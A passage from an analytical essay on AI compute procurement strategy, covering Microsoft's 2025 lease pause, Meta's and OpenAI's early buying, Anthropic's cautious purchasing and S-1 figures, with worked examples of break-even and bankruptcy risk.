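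Microsoft gave different reasons at different times. When it ended the first leases, it cited delays in power and facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025). In March, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, it said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas and that its plan to spend $80 billion that fiscal year was on track. TD Cowen's analysts believed that Microsoft had mainly decided not to support additional training for OpenAI, and that it had more data centre space than its demand forecast required, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*.

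In the November interview, Nadella largely confirmed the point about OpenAI. He had not wanted Microsoft to become the host for one company, especially since he expected every large AI lab to build its own data centres eventually. He also wanted capacity in more countries. Nvidia's faster release schedule was "a big factor", but only one of several, so Microsoft paused only partly to wait for better chips.

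### The shortage that followed

In mid-2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the company's capacity shortage to ease during the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, but by October she no longer did. "We know we're behind," she said, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the quarter that ended in September, although Microsoft had predicted $30 billion.

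Hood said on the October call that for several years Microsoft had been short of space and power to run chips, not chips themselves. Azure, its cloud business, bore most of the lost revenue because Microsoft first supplied its own products, such as the AI assistant Copilot. Hood could not give an exact figure for the loss but confirmed that Azure's number "could be higher". Azure had grown 40% over the year. By then Microsoft was renting capacity from neoclouds to cover part of the shortfall.

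The shortage continued into 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft was turning away new AI labs that wanted to rent GPUs, and that he wished he could take more of them but "we just cannot". In the quarter to June, Microsoft added another gigawatt of capacity and was on track to roughly double its total in two years, but demand still exceeded supply.

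Azure's revenue in the following quarter was $33.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Capital spending was $45.2 billion, short of the more than $50 billion Microsoft had forecast. Hood attributed the shortfall partly to other companies delivering capacity late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She expected capital spending of about $170 billion for calendar 2026 and said that demand still exceeded supply. The $170 billion excludes some data centre leases that Microsoft would have counted before an accounting change in July.

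### Whether the pause cost Microsoft business

Microsoft lost business because of the pause, though nobody outside the company can say how much. SemiAnalysis had forecast that Microsoft would have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, but lowered the forecast to about 9.5 after the pause. Microsoft added a gigawatt in one quarter in mid-2026, and at that pace it could build the missing 3.5 gigawatts in less than a year. The 1.5 gigawatts due in 2025 and 2026 probably mattered more, because they would have opened during the shortage. In July 2026 Hood reported that whenever Microsoft freed up capacity through greater efficiency, it quickly earned money from it.

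Critics' larger charge is that Microsoft gave up too much of OpenAI's business. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Oracle signed contracts with OpenAI worth over $420 billion within a year. It estimates Oracle's gross profit on these at about $150 billion, or $30 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's total gross profit of $194 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. It also reports that Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon took the sites Microsoft gave up, and that Microsoft was now paying neoclouds a profit margin for capacity it could have built. In an interview with Nadella, Dylan Patel said Microsoft had "created a hyperscaler" by refusing OpenAI's business, and predicted that Oracle would overtake Microsoft by the end of 2027.

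Nadella replied that Microsoft had not wanted this business, which would have meant hosting one model company under contracts of limited length. He wants many customers who rent accelerators and also buy storage, databases and other services, on which Microsoft earns much of its margin. On the October call, he said of the demand Microsoft had turned down, "the day after, I feel better". He answered "Not really" when Stratechery asked in 2026 whether Microsoft had underinvested.

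Ontiveros and colleagues conceded part of this. If Microsoft had taken all of OpenAI's contracts, OpenAI would have accounted for close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years. Oracle was earning a return of about 20% on its AI investment, against 35 to 40% for Microsoft as a whole. But they calculated that Microsoft's return on AI, excluding the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, was not much higher than Oracle's.

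The $150 billion is a poor measure of what the pause cost Microsoft, because it depends on OpenAI paying in full. The same analysts noted that Microsoft also lost some of the work because it built slowly. Oracle opened its site in Abilene, Texas, 16 months after breaking ground, while Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not running after more than two years. Microsoft could also still sell to other labs later. According to Herrera, Anthropic had promised by October 2026 to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute by May 2033.

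Dylan Patel objected, more convincingly, that Microsoft could have built the 3.5 gigawatts and used them for Azure and its own products, without giving any to OpenAI. Nadella answered that he might want the capacity elsewhere, such as in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, because some countries restrict where companies may process data. He also asked whether it was better to "overbuild three and a half in 2027" or to spread the building over 2027 and 2028.

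The point about location is not very convincing. Microsoft pulled back in places including Britain, the Nordic countries, Japan and India, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The point about timing is more convincing for 2027 than for the freeze on buildings due in 2025 and 2026, when Microsoft was short of space and power. It could have secured the buildings first and bought the chips later, much as Anthropic does. Hood was confident that Microsoft would use all of its data centre space over 15 to 20 years, and in July 2026 the company raised the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. In the quarter that had just ended, roughly two thirds of its capital spending had gone on short-lived equipment, mainly chips.

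Nadella's argument is a better reason to buy chips in steps than to delay the buildings that hold them. His point about power and cooling is still a reason not to build too far ahead, since an empty data centre earns nothing and may need an expensive refit for the next generation of hardware. But Microsoft could have built earlier, accepted some of that expense, and had somewhere to put its chips in 2026.

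Steady buying helps most if demand falls. Demand for AI compute has not fallen since the pause, so Microsoft has given up business for protection it has not yet needed. Its customers are more varied than if it had taken all of OpenAI's contracts. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI developers. In July 2026, Nadella told analysts that people in the industry were reading about 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that he expected AI to have ups and downs too.

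## The case for buying early in case AGI comes soon

In October 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the opposite policy to Nadella's. He told investors that some people expect superintelligence within a few years and others in five years, seven years or longer, and that Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than humans, a bigger step than AGI, but the same reasoning about timing applies to both.

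If superintelligence took longer, Zuckerberg said, Meta would first use the extra compute in its core business, ranking posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It could also sell compute to outsiders, who he said were asking for it almost every week. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years ahead of its needs. It would then slow construction and grow into the capacity it had, with "some loss and depreciation".

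| | Meta buys early | Meta does not buy early |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes within a few years | Meta has the compute to develop and sell the new AI | Meta is short of compute and competes for it with everyone else |
| AGI takes longer | Meta uses the extra compute, rents it out or slows construction, while its chips lose value | Meta buys better chips for less, but its existing business has less compute in the meantime |

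The argument is that Meta should buy early, even if it thinks AGI will probably come late, when the possible loss from waiting is much larger than the loss from buying too soon. If AGI comes late, an early purchase loses Meta part of what it paid, but if AGI comes soon and Meta has waited, it may miss the most valuable market in technology. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much Meta would lose by buying too soon, and Zuckerberg gave no figure for that.

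### What it costs to be two years early

A company that buys chips early and pauses building later saves less from the pause than it spent on the early purchase. Suppose it buys a $100 chip two years before it needs one, then skips a later purchase to make up for it. At the rates in the earlier example, the skipped purchase would have cost $45, or $37 in today's money, so buying two years early costs a net $63. The first year accounts for $39 of this, which is the break-even first-year value, and the second year adds $24. If 10% of the chips fail each year, the total rises to about $70.

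If the chip sits idle, the company loses the whole $63, but any income from the chip in the meantime reduces that loss. Suppose it earns $30 in the first year and $20 in the second, as new chips get cheaper. That income is worth a little over $48 today, so the company loses about $14.

Suppose AGI arrives in the second year and the chip earns $150 that year. The early buyer ends up with $104 more than a company that waited two years. The table shows how likely AGI must be for the early purchase to pay off on average. In the table, any arrival within two years counts as an arrival in the second year.

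| What the chip earns | Loss if AGI does not arrive | Gain if AGI arrives | Chance of AGI within two years needed to buy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, then $20 (or $150 with AGI) | $14 | $104 | 12% |
| $30, then $30 (or $150 with AGI) | $6 | $104 | 5% |
| $15, then $10 (or $150 with AGI) | $39 | $89 | 30% |
| Nothing (or $150 with AGI) | $63 | $74 | 46% |
| $30, then $20 (or $60 with AGI) | $14 | $22 | 40% |

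The chance of AGI within two years is 37% if the median forecast is three years away and 13% if it is ten years away. Even a company with long timelines can just about justify buying early if the chips earn a reasonable amount in ordinary use, but even one with short timelines should wait if they would sit idle. Zuckerberg's case for buying early therefore depends at least as much on Meta's advertising business as on his view of superintelligence.

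In October 2025 he described that business as "compute-starved". Meta kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of infrastructure and then finding profitable uses for more. Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that doubling the number of GPUs used to train its main ad-ranking model, together with adopting a new model design, raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. A gain like that is worth a lot to a company with $58 billion of advertising revenue in a quarter. But it doesn't show what the next doubling would bring, and each further batch of chips will probably add less. When an analyst asked how advertising results scale with compute, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said she had no very precise answer.

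Suppose Meta spends $35 billion in one year on chips it doesn't need for another two. At the rates in the example, it would lose about $5 billion if its advertising business used the chips in the meantime and about $22 billion if they sat idle. Meta could survive either loss. Its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $22.9 billion without a large legal settlement, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). But $22 billion is much more than "some loss", and a less profitable company might not recover from it.

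Having buildings early costs much less than having chips early. If a $100 building would cost the same in two years and does not go out of date, building it two years early costs only the interest, about $17. Zuckerberg spoke of front-loading "capacity", which can mean land and buildings as well as chips. On the same call, Li said that Meta was preparing data centre sites in stages so it could add capacity quickly when needed.

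### How Meta's plans changed in 2026

Meta expected capital spending of $70 to $72 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it forecast $115 to $135 billion for 2026, and attributed the increase to Meta Superintelligence Labs (its AI research division) and its core business. It later raised the range to $125 to $145 billion, then narrowed it to $130 to $145 billion in July, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Gerut reported that the range was $135 to $145 billion by October.

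Meta's explanation also changed. Zuckerberg's in October 2025 began with the range of dates when superintelligence might arrive, while Li's in July 2026 began with the shortage of compute. She said the industry had built too little capacity for the wave of AI adoption, which made existing capacity "extremely valuable". Meta was planning to have as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, she said, and had profitable uses for more compute than it could get, including in its core business.

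Li described a different plan for 2028 and later. Meta would secure land and power now, and decide on chips and other expensive items "further in the future", when it knew more about demand. This resembles Anthropic's approach. Meta is therefore securing early the part of a data centre that keeps its value, and buying chips early only for years in which it is confident of using them. This is more cautious than Zuckerberg's statement suggested, and the arithmetic above supports it.

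Meta has not yet needed to slow down. It has started exploring selling compute. Stanciuc's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026) says that Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business for its excess capacity. Later that month Zuckerberg said that Meta was receiving many offers to buy its compute for significantly more than it had paid. He expected higher margins from selling AI services that run on it, and thought it would be foolish to sell all of the compute for a short-term profit.

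These offers show that an early buyer could have got its money back in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because they came during a shortage. Meta would have the most compute to spare if demand for AI fell short across the industry, but other companies would then have spare chips too. If AGI arrived late but demand for ordinary AI stayed strong, renting out compute would work well, so Zuckerberg's plan protects Meta against late AGI much better than against a fall in demand.

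Early buying has also cut Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, although Meta's cash and securities also roughly doubled, to $90.3 billion. In January Li had expected the business to generate enough cash to pay for the year's infrastructure. By October Meta was planning a new class of stock to help fund its AI work, Gerut reported. A company that relies more on outside money can be less sure of surviving a couple of years with too many chips.

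### Dylan Patel's argument for committing now

Zuckerberg accepted that chips bought early would lose value. In March 2026, Dylan Patel argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that they may gain value instead. He contrasted two ways to value an old chip.

One way to value an older chip is to compare it with a new one. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance while raising the price by 50% to 100%. By this reasoning, if an H100 rented for $2 an hour in 2024, it should rent for about $1 in 2026, when the next generation is plentiful, and about $0.70 in 2027. Patel thought these estimates would be right if suppliers could make unlimited numbers of the newest chip.

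Patel preferred to value a chip by the revenue it can generate. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, is far better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 produces more output than it did with GPT-4, and customers value that output more. Patel guessed that the potential market was between a few billion dollars and tens of billions for GPT-4's output, and over $100 billion for GPT-5.4's. He concluded that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier. He thought that only OpenAI and Anthropic saw compute this way so far, and that a buyer should commit before everyone else did.

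His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, extended the argument to AGI. By some estimates, an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If one chip could do the work of a person who produces $100,000 of value a year, it would earn back a $30,000 purchase price in less than four months. At that rate of return, the $100 chip in the example would earn over $330 a year, more than twice the assumed $150. But the brain comparison is very rough, and competition among millions of such chips would push down the price of their work.

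A long contract lets a buyer keep this gain. Dylan Patel said that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that some AI labs had recently agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent one for two or three years. Suppose a lab signed a five-year contract at $2 an hour and a rival has to renew at $2.40. If each rents 100,000 chips, the first lab pays $350 million a year less for the same compute. Good suppliers may also have no chips left to rent to the rival.

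Patel expects the price of matching today's capacity to rise. If it rises 20% in a year, a chip that costs $100 now will cost $120, which is worth $109 today. The break-even first-year value in the earlier formula is then minus $9, so buying now is the better choice even if the chip earns nothing in its first year, whatever the buyer believes about AGI.

All of this depends on the shortage lasting. If chip makers catch up with demand, rental prices for older chips will again depend on how they compare with new ones, and a buyer with a five-year contract will be locked into a high price. A cloud company that also expects rental prices to rise will ask for more now or offer shorter contracts, so the buyer gains only if it expects a larger rise than the supplier does. Patel's account suggests that this was true of many past contracts. CoreWeave, for example, had rented out more than 98% of its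 compute for over three years, and could charge the higher prices only on new capacity.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has acted on this advice more than any other lab. Besides its contracts with Oracle, it agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, and in November it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that month that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025.

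Altman's reasons were similar to Zuckerberg's. Large infrastructure projects take a long time to build, so OpenAI had to start early, and he thought having too little compute was a more likely and more serious risk than having too much. But OpenAI has no advertising business on the scale of Meta's to use spare chips or pay for them. If its revenue grows too slowly, it will have to raise more money, renegotiate or default. Much of the loss would then fall on the suppliers that borrowed to build for it.

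Dylan Patel recalled that in late 2025 share prices fell at Oracle and CoreWeave because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay, and that suppliers refused to sign new deals with it for about four months. Suppliers were willing again after OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it had raised $110 billion. A lab that wants to buy early must therefore persuade others to finance it, and they can lose confidence for months at a time.

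OpenAI also lowered its public spending plans. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, a plan tied more closely to its expected revenue. The earlier figure was $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, compared with $120 billion a year for $600 billion over five years. Since OpenAI would spend more in the later years, the real reduction may be smaller than these averages suggest.

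Patel thought OpenAI's early deals had given it much better access to compute than Anthropic, which had been more cautious. Yet he expected the two to finish 2026 with similar amounts, about five or six gigawatts for Anthropic and slightly more for OpenAI. On that forecast, OpenAI's main advantage was a lower price, because Anthropic had to pay extra for capacity it bought at the last minute.

### When every company buys early

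Buying early costs more when many companies do it at once. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expected technology companies' capital spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut. Factories cannot expand that quickly, so part of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. If all buyers spread their orders over a longer period, they might get the same computing power for less.

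No single company can lower prices much by waiting. Suppose ten equal buyers push the price up by 20%, each contributing a tenth of the increase. A company that drops out still faces a price 18% higher, and its rivals have more chips than it does. This argument is a little weaker for Meta, which accounts for about 18% of the spending that Otto forecast for 2026 and is large enough to affect prices. But when Microsoft gave up data centre sites in 2025, Meta and others took them over. If Meta cut its orders during a shortage, its rivals would probably buy most of the chips, and the price would hardly fall. The companies could do better by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law might prevent this.

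Early orders can also reduce later prices because chip makers build factories when they expect customers, though the orders help only after those factories open. Li told investors that supply chains would have to grow to provide the capacity that Meta and others will need. If nobody ordered ahead, the shortage when AGI arrives would be worse.

A company that cannot lower the price may still be able to avoid a temporary increase by waiting. Suppose the rush adds 20% to the price of the $100 chip. If the increase is permanent, the break-even first-year value rises from $39 to $47, and the yearly chance of AGI needed to justify buying now rises from 7.5% to 14%. A company with a median AGI forecast of three years, which implies a 21% chance each year, should still buy. If the price returns to its old trend within a year, the break-even value is $59 and the yearly chance needed is 24%, so the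 same company should wait unless the shortage also raises what the chip earns in the meantime.

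## The case for limited purchases despite short timelines

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has some of the shortest timelines in the industry, yet early in 2026 he thought his company was spending somewhat less on compute than some of its rivals. Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in their February interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*.

### Fast technology and slower revenue

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do the digital work that people do. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one or two years, perhaps three. Patel could not reconcile these forecasts with caution about compute. He argued that such systems could earn trillions of dollars, so a company that expects them soon should want the biggest data centre it can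 get. Caution would make more sense for someone with longer timelines.

Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. He said trillions in revenue might follow the AI by a year or two, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. An AI might invent a cure quickly, but someone still has to manufacture the drug and get it through regulators. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reaches big companies months later than start-ups, because the big companies' lawyers and security teams have to approve it.

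A lab has to reserve data centres one or two years before it can use them, so at the start of 2026 Anthropic was choosing its compute for 2027 without knowing what its revenue would be that year. Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it reserved too much and growth came a year late.

### The trillion-dollar example

Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that expected this growth could reserve $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed a five-year contract, which would total $5 trillion. He said nothing could save the company if its revenue then came to only $800 billion.

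That case is less hopeless than he suggested. The company would be short by $200 billion a year, before paying any staff. But if revenue was still growing tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in about five weeks. Even if revenue was only doubling each year, it would get there in about four months, and the total shortfall would be around $33 billion. Lenders might well cover that, so revenue of $800 billion would be ruinous mainly if growth stopped there.

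Amodei's other two cases, fivefold growth and growth that comes a year late, are much worse. The table compares them with a smaller purchase of $300 billion a year, a figure he also used in the interview.

| Revenue growth from the start of 2026 | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Left after paying for $1 trillion of compute a year | Left after paying for $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
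| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | Nothing | $700 billion |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | −$200 billion | $500 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

If growth comes a year late and then continues at tenfold a year, the company with the $1 trillion contract would need about $610 billion in outside funding before its revenue caught up. With the $300 billion contract, it would need about $56 billion. A leading lab might raise $56 billion, but no company has ever raised close to $610 billion.

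### Why bankruptcy changes the choice

The large purchase can be the wrong choice for a lab even if its expected return is high. In a hypothetical example, revenue from AGI has a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of arriving a year late.

| | Small purchase | Large purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue arrives on time | Gains $150 billion | Gains $300 billion |
| Revenue arrives a year late and the company survives | Loses $20 billion, then gains $150 billion | Loses $100 billion, then gains $300 billion |
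| Revenue arrives a year late and the company runs out of money | Does not happen | Loses all its capital |

A company with large profits from another business, such as Meta's from advertising, can cover its losses in the bad year. Its expected gain is $250 billion from the large purchase and $140 billion from the small one, so it should make the large one.

A lab with $50 billion of capital and no other business can survive a $20 billion loss but not a $100 billion one. The large purchase gives it an even chance of gaining $300 billion or losing its $50 billion, for an expected gain of $125 billion. That is less than the $140 billion it can expect from the small purchase, because a bankrupt lab also misses the revenue that arrives a year later. The lab should make the large purchase only if the chance of revenue arriving on time is above about 55%.

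A loan could in principle get the lab through the bad year, but lenders cannot easily tell a one-year delay in revenue from a permanent shortfall. They will therefore be most reluctant to lend just when the lab needs the money.

Amodei thought Anthropic had some protection because its business customers are steadier than consumers and its better profit margins leave more room for error. He believed it had bought enough compute to benefit from strong growth, though not from another full year of tenfold growth. He had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet".

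### Diminishing returns to research

A lab can also use spare compute for research, so Patel asked why Anthropic would not buy more and use it to improve its AI. Amodei answered with a simplified example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute. The lab uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want less than the lab expected, more of the compute goes to research and the profit disappears.

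If the lab raises the research share from 50% to 70%, it has 1.4 times as much research compute. But a model's performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so this gives about 15% of the improvement that a tenfold increase would. Amodei thought the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

This is a good reason not to spend everything on research, but a weaker reason to keep the total small. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion of compute gives about half the improvement of a tenfold increase, which is still a large gain. The logarithm also describes performance, not revenue, and many customers may switch to a model that is only slightly better. Patel said the extra compute would matter if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt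 first.

### Whether the delay answers Patel

Dwarkesh Patel objected that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If established companies were slow to hire the AI systems, he said, the systems could start their own companies or work on AI research. He thought Amodei's purchases would suit someone who expected AI to be ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. In his March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, he explained that he had been arguing that Amodei's statements were inconsistent, not predicting AGI in two years himself. He reasoned that a chip that did a skilled person's work would pay for itself within months.

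Amodei's distinction between the date of AGI and the date of revenue is the answer to most of this. A lab must pay its suppliers in cash, whatever its AI can do. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and, if it arrives, a 40% chance that very large revenue follows within a year. The chance of both is 20%, well below the 55% that the lab in the example needs. An AI system that spends 2028 on drug research may be enormously valuable, but it won't earn the money for that year's compute bills. New companies run by AI would also need time to find customers.

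This answer is weaker for later years. Amodei also said he found it hard to imagine AI not earning trillions of dollars before 2030. If so, a lab should already be preparing to have a lot of compute in 2029. He replied that the industry was doing this. By his rough figures, it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt, that costs $3 to $4.5 trillion a year. Those figures cover the whole industry, and he would not say what Anthropic's share would be.

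His views are therefore consistent with limited purchases for 2027, but they also imply very large commitments for the end of the decade. Anthropic made such commitments over the following months.

### Anthropic's deals in 2026

Demand grew faster than Anthropic had planned for. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Growing at a rate of tenfold a year, it would have reached only about half that by May.

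In March, Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of compute and would need well over 5 by the end of the year. He said it now had to rent from weaker suppliers than Google and Amazon, or take over chips as other customers' short contracts ran out. It could also let the big clouds run its models on their own chips and share the revenue with them. Dwarkesh Patel put the markup for buying late at about 50%.

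Anthropic's largest new source of quick capacity was SpaceX. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed SpaceX deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that two of the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After initial periods that run to January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that SpaceX requested the short term, though it also looks like the flexibility a cautious buyer would ask for. He thought SpaceX "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

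The Google and Broadcom arrangement is much firmer. Anthropic has agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy the machines and will repay the lenders from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. Broadcom would then cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

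The interest rates give some idea of how likely lenders thought bankruptcy was. Lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. If they expected to recover half their money after a default, the extra 2.75 points would cover a yearly default risk of 5 or 6%. Their actual estimate was probably lower, since lenders also charge for uncertainty.

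The lease is part of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. So even before the interview, Anthropic planned to invest more than five times its annualised revenue. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that by 2026 the company's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

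Anthropic also signed long contracts with large cloud providers. By November it had committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Contracts with smaller suppliers are easier to terminate, but those suppliers are less certain to deliver. On November 19, the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic could terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which had missed a deadline for securing a lease. Another $44.6 billion contracted with Nscale depended on financing that had not yet been secured. If the capacity never arrived, Anthropic would not have to pay for it but would again be short of compute.

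### The November filing

In its updated S-1 of November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and a loss of $567 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

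Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the previous quarter. Much of the expensive capacity probably came from SpaceX, whose largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.0 billion that quarter.

The filing also put Anthropic's future commitments at about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this excludes another $150 to $175 billion in expected compute payments. But only about $70 billion falls due in the first year. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue over the same period of $82 billion if growth keeps slowing and $194 billion if it holds at the third quarter's pace. Even the lower figure would cover the payments, but it would leave little for staff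 and other expenses.

Anthropic has two further protections. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion more. It is also asking business customers to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments in return for lower prices. But at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn.

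### What caution cost and what it avoided

Anthropic did not publish the premium it paid for short-term compute, so these estimates are rough. If the markup was 50%, the $5.0 billion of capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under earlier long-term contracts, so buying late cost an extra $1.7 billion in the quarter. If the markup was 20%, about the difference between renting an H100 at $2.40 an hour and at $2, buying late cost an extra $0.8 billion. At either markup, Anthropic would have made an operating profit without the premium. Part of the premium is unavoidable, since any company with unpredictable demand will sometimes rent at short notice. Under an early contract, Anthropic would also have paid for capacity earlier in the year, perhaps before it needed all of it.

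Lost sales may have cost Anthropic about as much as the premium did. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, according to Patience. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. If more capacity had raised third-quarter revenue by 10%, or $1.7 billion, Anthropic would have kept about $1.1 billion after paying for the compute. This assumes, as in Amodei's simplified lab, that each dollar of compute for customers brings in three dollars of revenue. Adding the premium would bring the cost of buying cautiously to between $2 billion and $3 billion for the quarter.

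The 10% is a guess, and factors other than a compute shortage also held back sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) blamed slower third-quarter growth partly on stronger competing models. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

Suppose Anthropic had followed the tenfold curve and reserved $100 billion of compute a year from the end of 2026. If revenue had only tripled, to $30 billion, the company would have been short by $70 billion a year, and the $30 billion it raised in early 2026 would have lasted about five months. A loss of $2 or $3 billion a quarter from being cautious is small compared with that shortfall, provided that such slow growth was a real possibility.

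Revenue grew faster than that. If it grows at the same rate in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will reach an annualised $100 billion, almost exactly on the tenfold curve. A lab that had based its 2026 plans on the curve would have survived and avoided most of the shortage.

The $1 trillion purchase for the end of 2027 still looks like a mistake. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which is between fourfold and fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $560 billion by the end of 2027. The $440 billion shortfall would be about three times the money and credit that Anthropic had in September. Amodei was therefore right to refuse the purchase, but he could have bought more for 2026.

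That second judgement relies on hindsight. The right size of purchase depends on how likely a good year was beforehand, and we cannot work that out from one good year. A lab that takes a 20% risk of bankruptcy will survive four times out of five, and each time its decision will look better than that of a rival that paid extra to avoid the risk. Amodei does not seem to think the problem has become easier. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that predicting how much compute the company would need was difficult, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

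## Whether buyers who waited have paid less

Companies that waited to buy accelerators have usually got more computing power for their money, because new chips kept improving. But those that waited until later in 2026 to rent them have usually paid more than they would have at the start of the year, because demand for compute exceeded supply.

### How much more a dollar buys

The 49% yearly improvement in the chip example comes from Epoch AI, which studied the chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The data covered 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

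performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Chips that take a larger share of spending therefore count for more. After correcting for inflation, Epoch AI fitted a steady growth rate to the twelve quarterly figures. Its best estimate is that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years.

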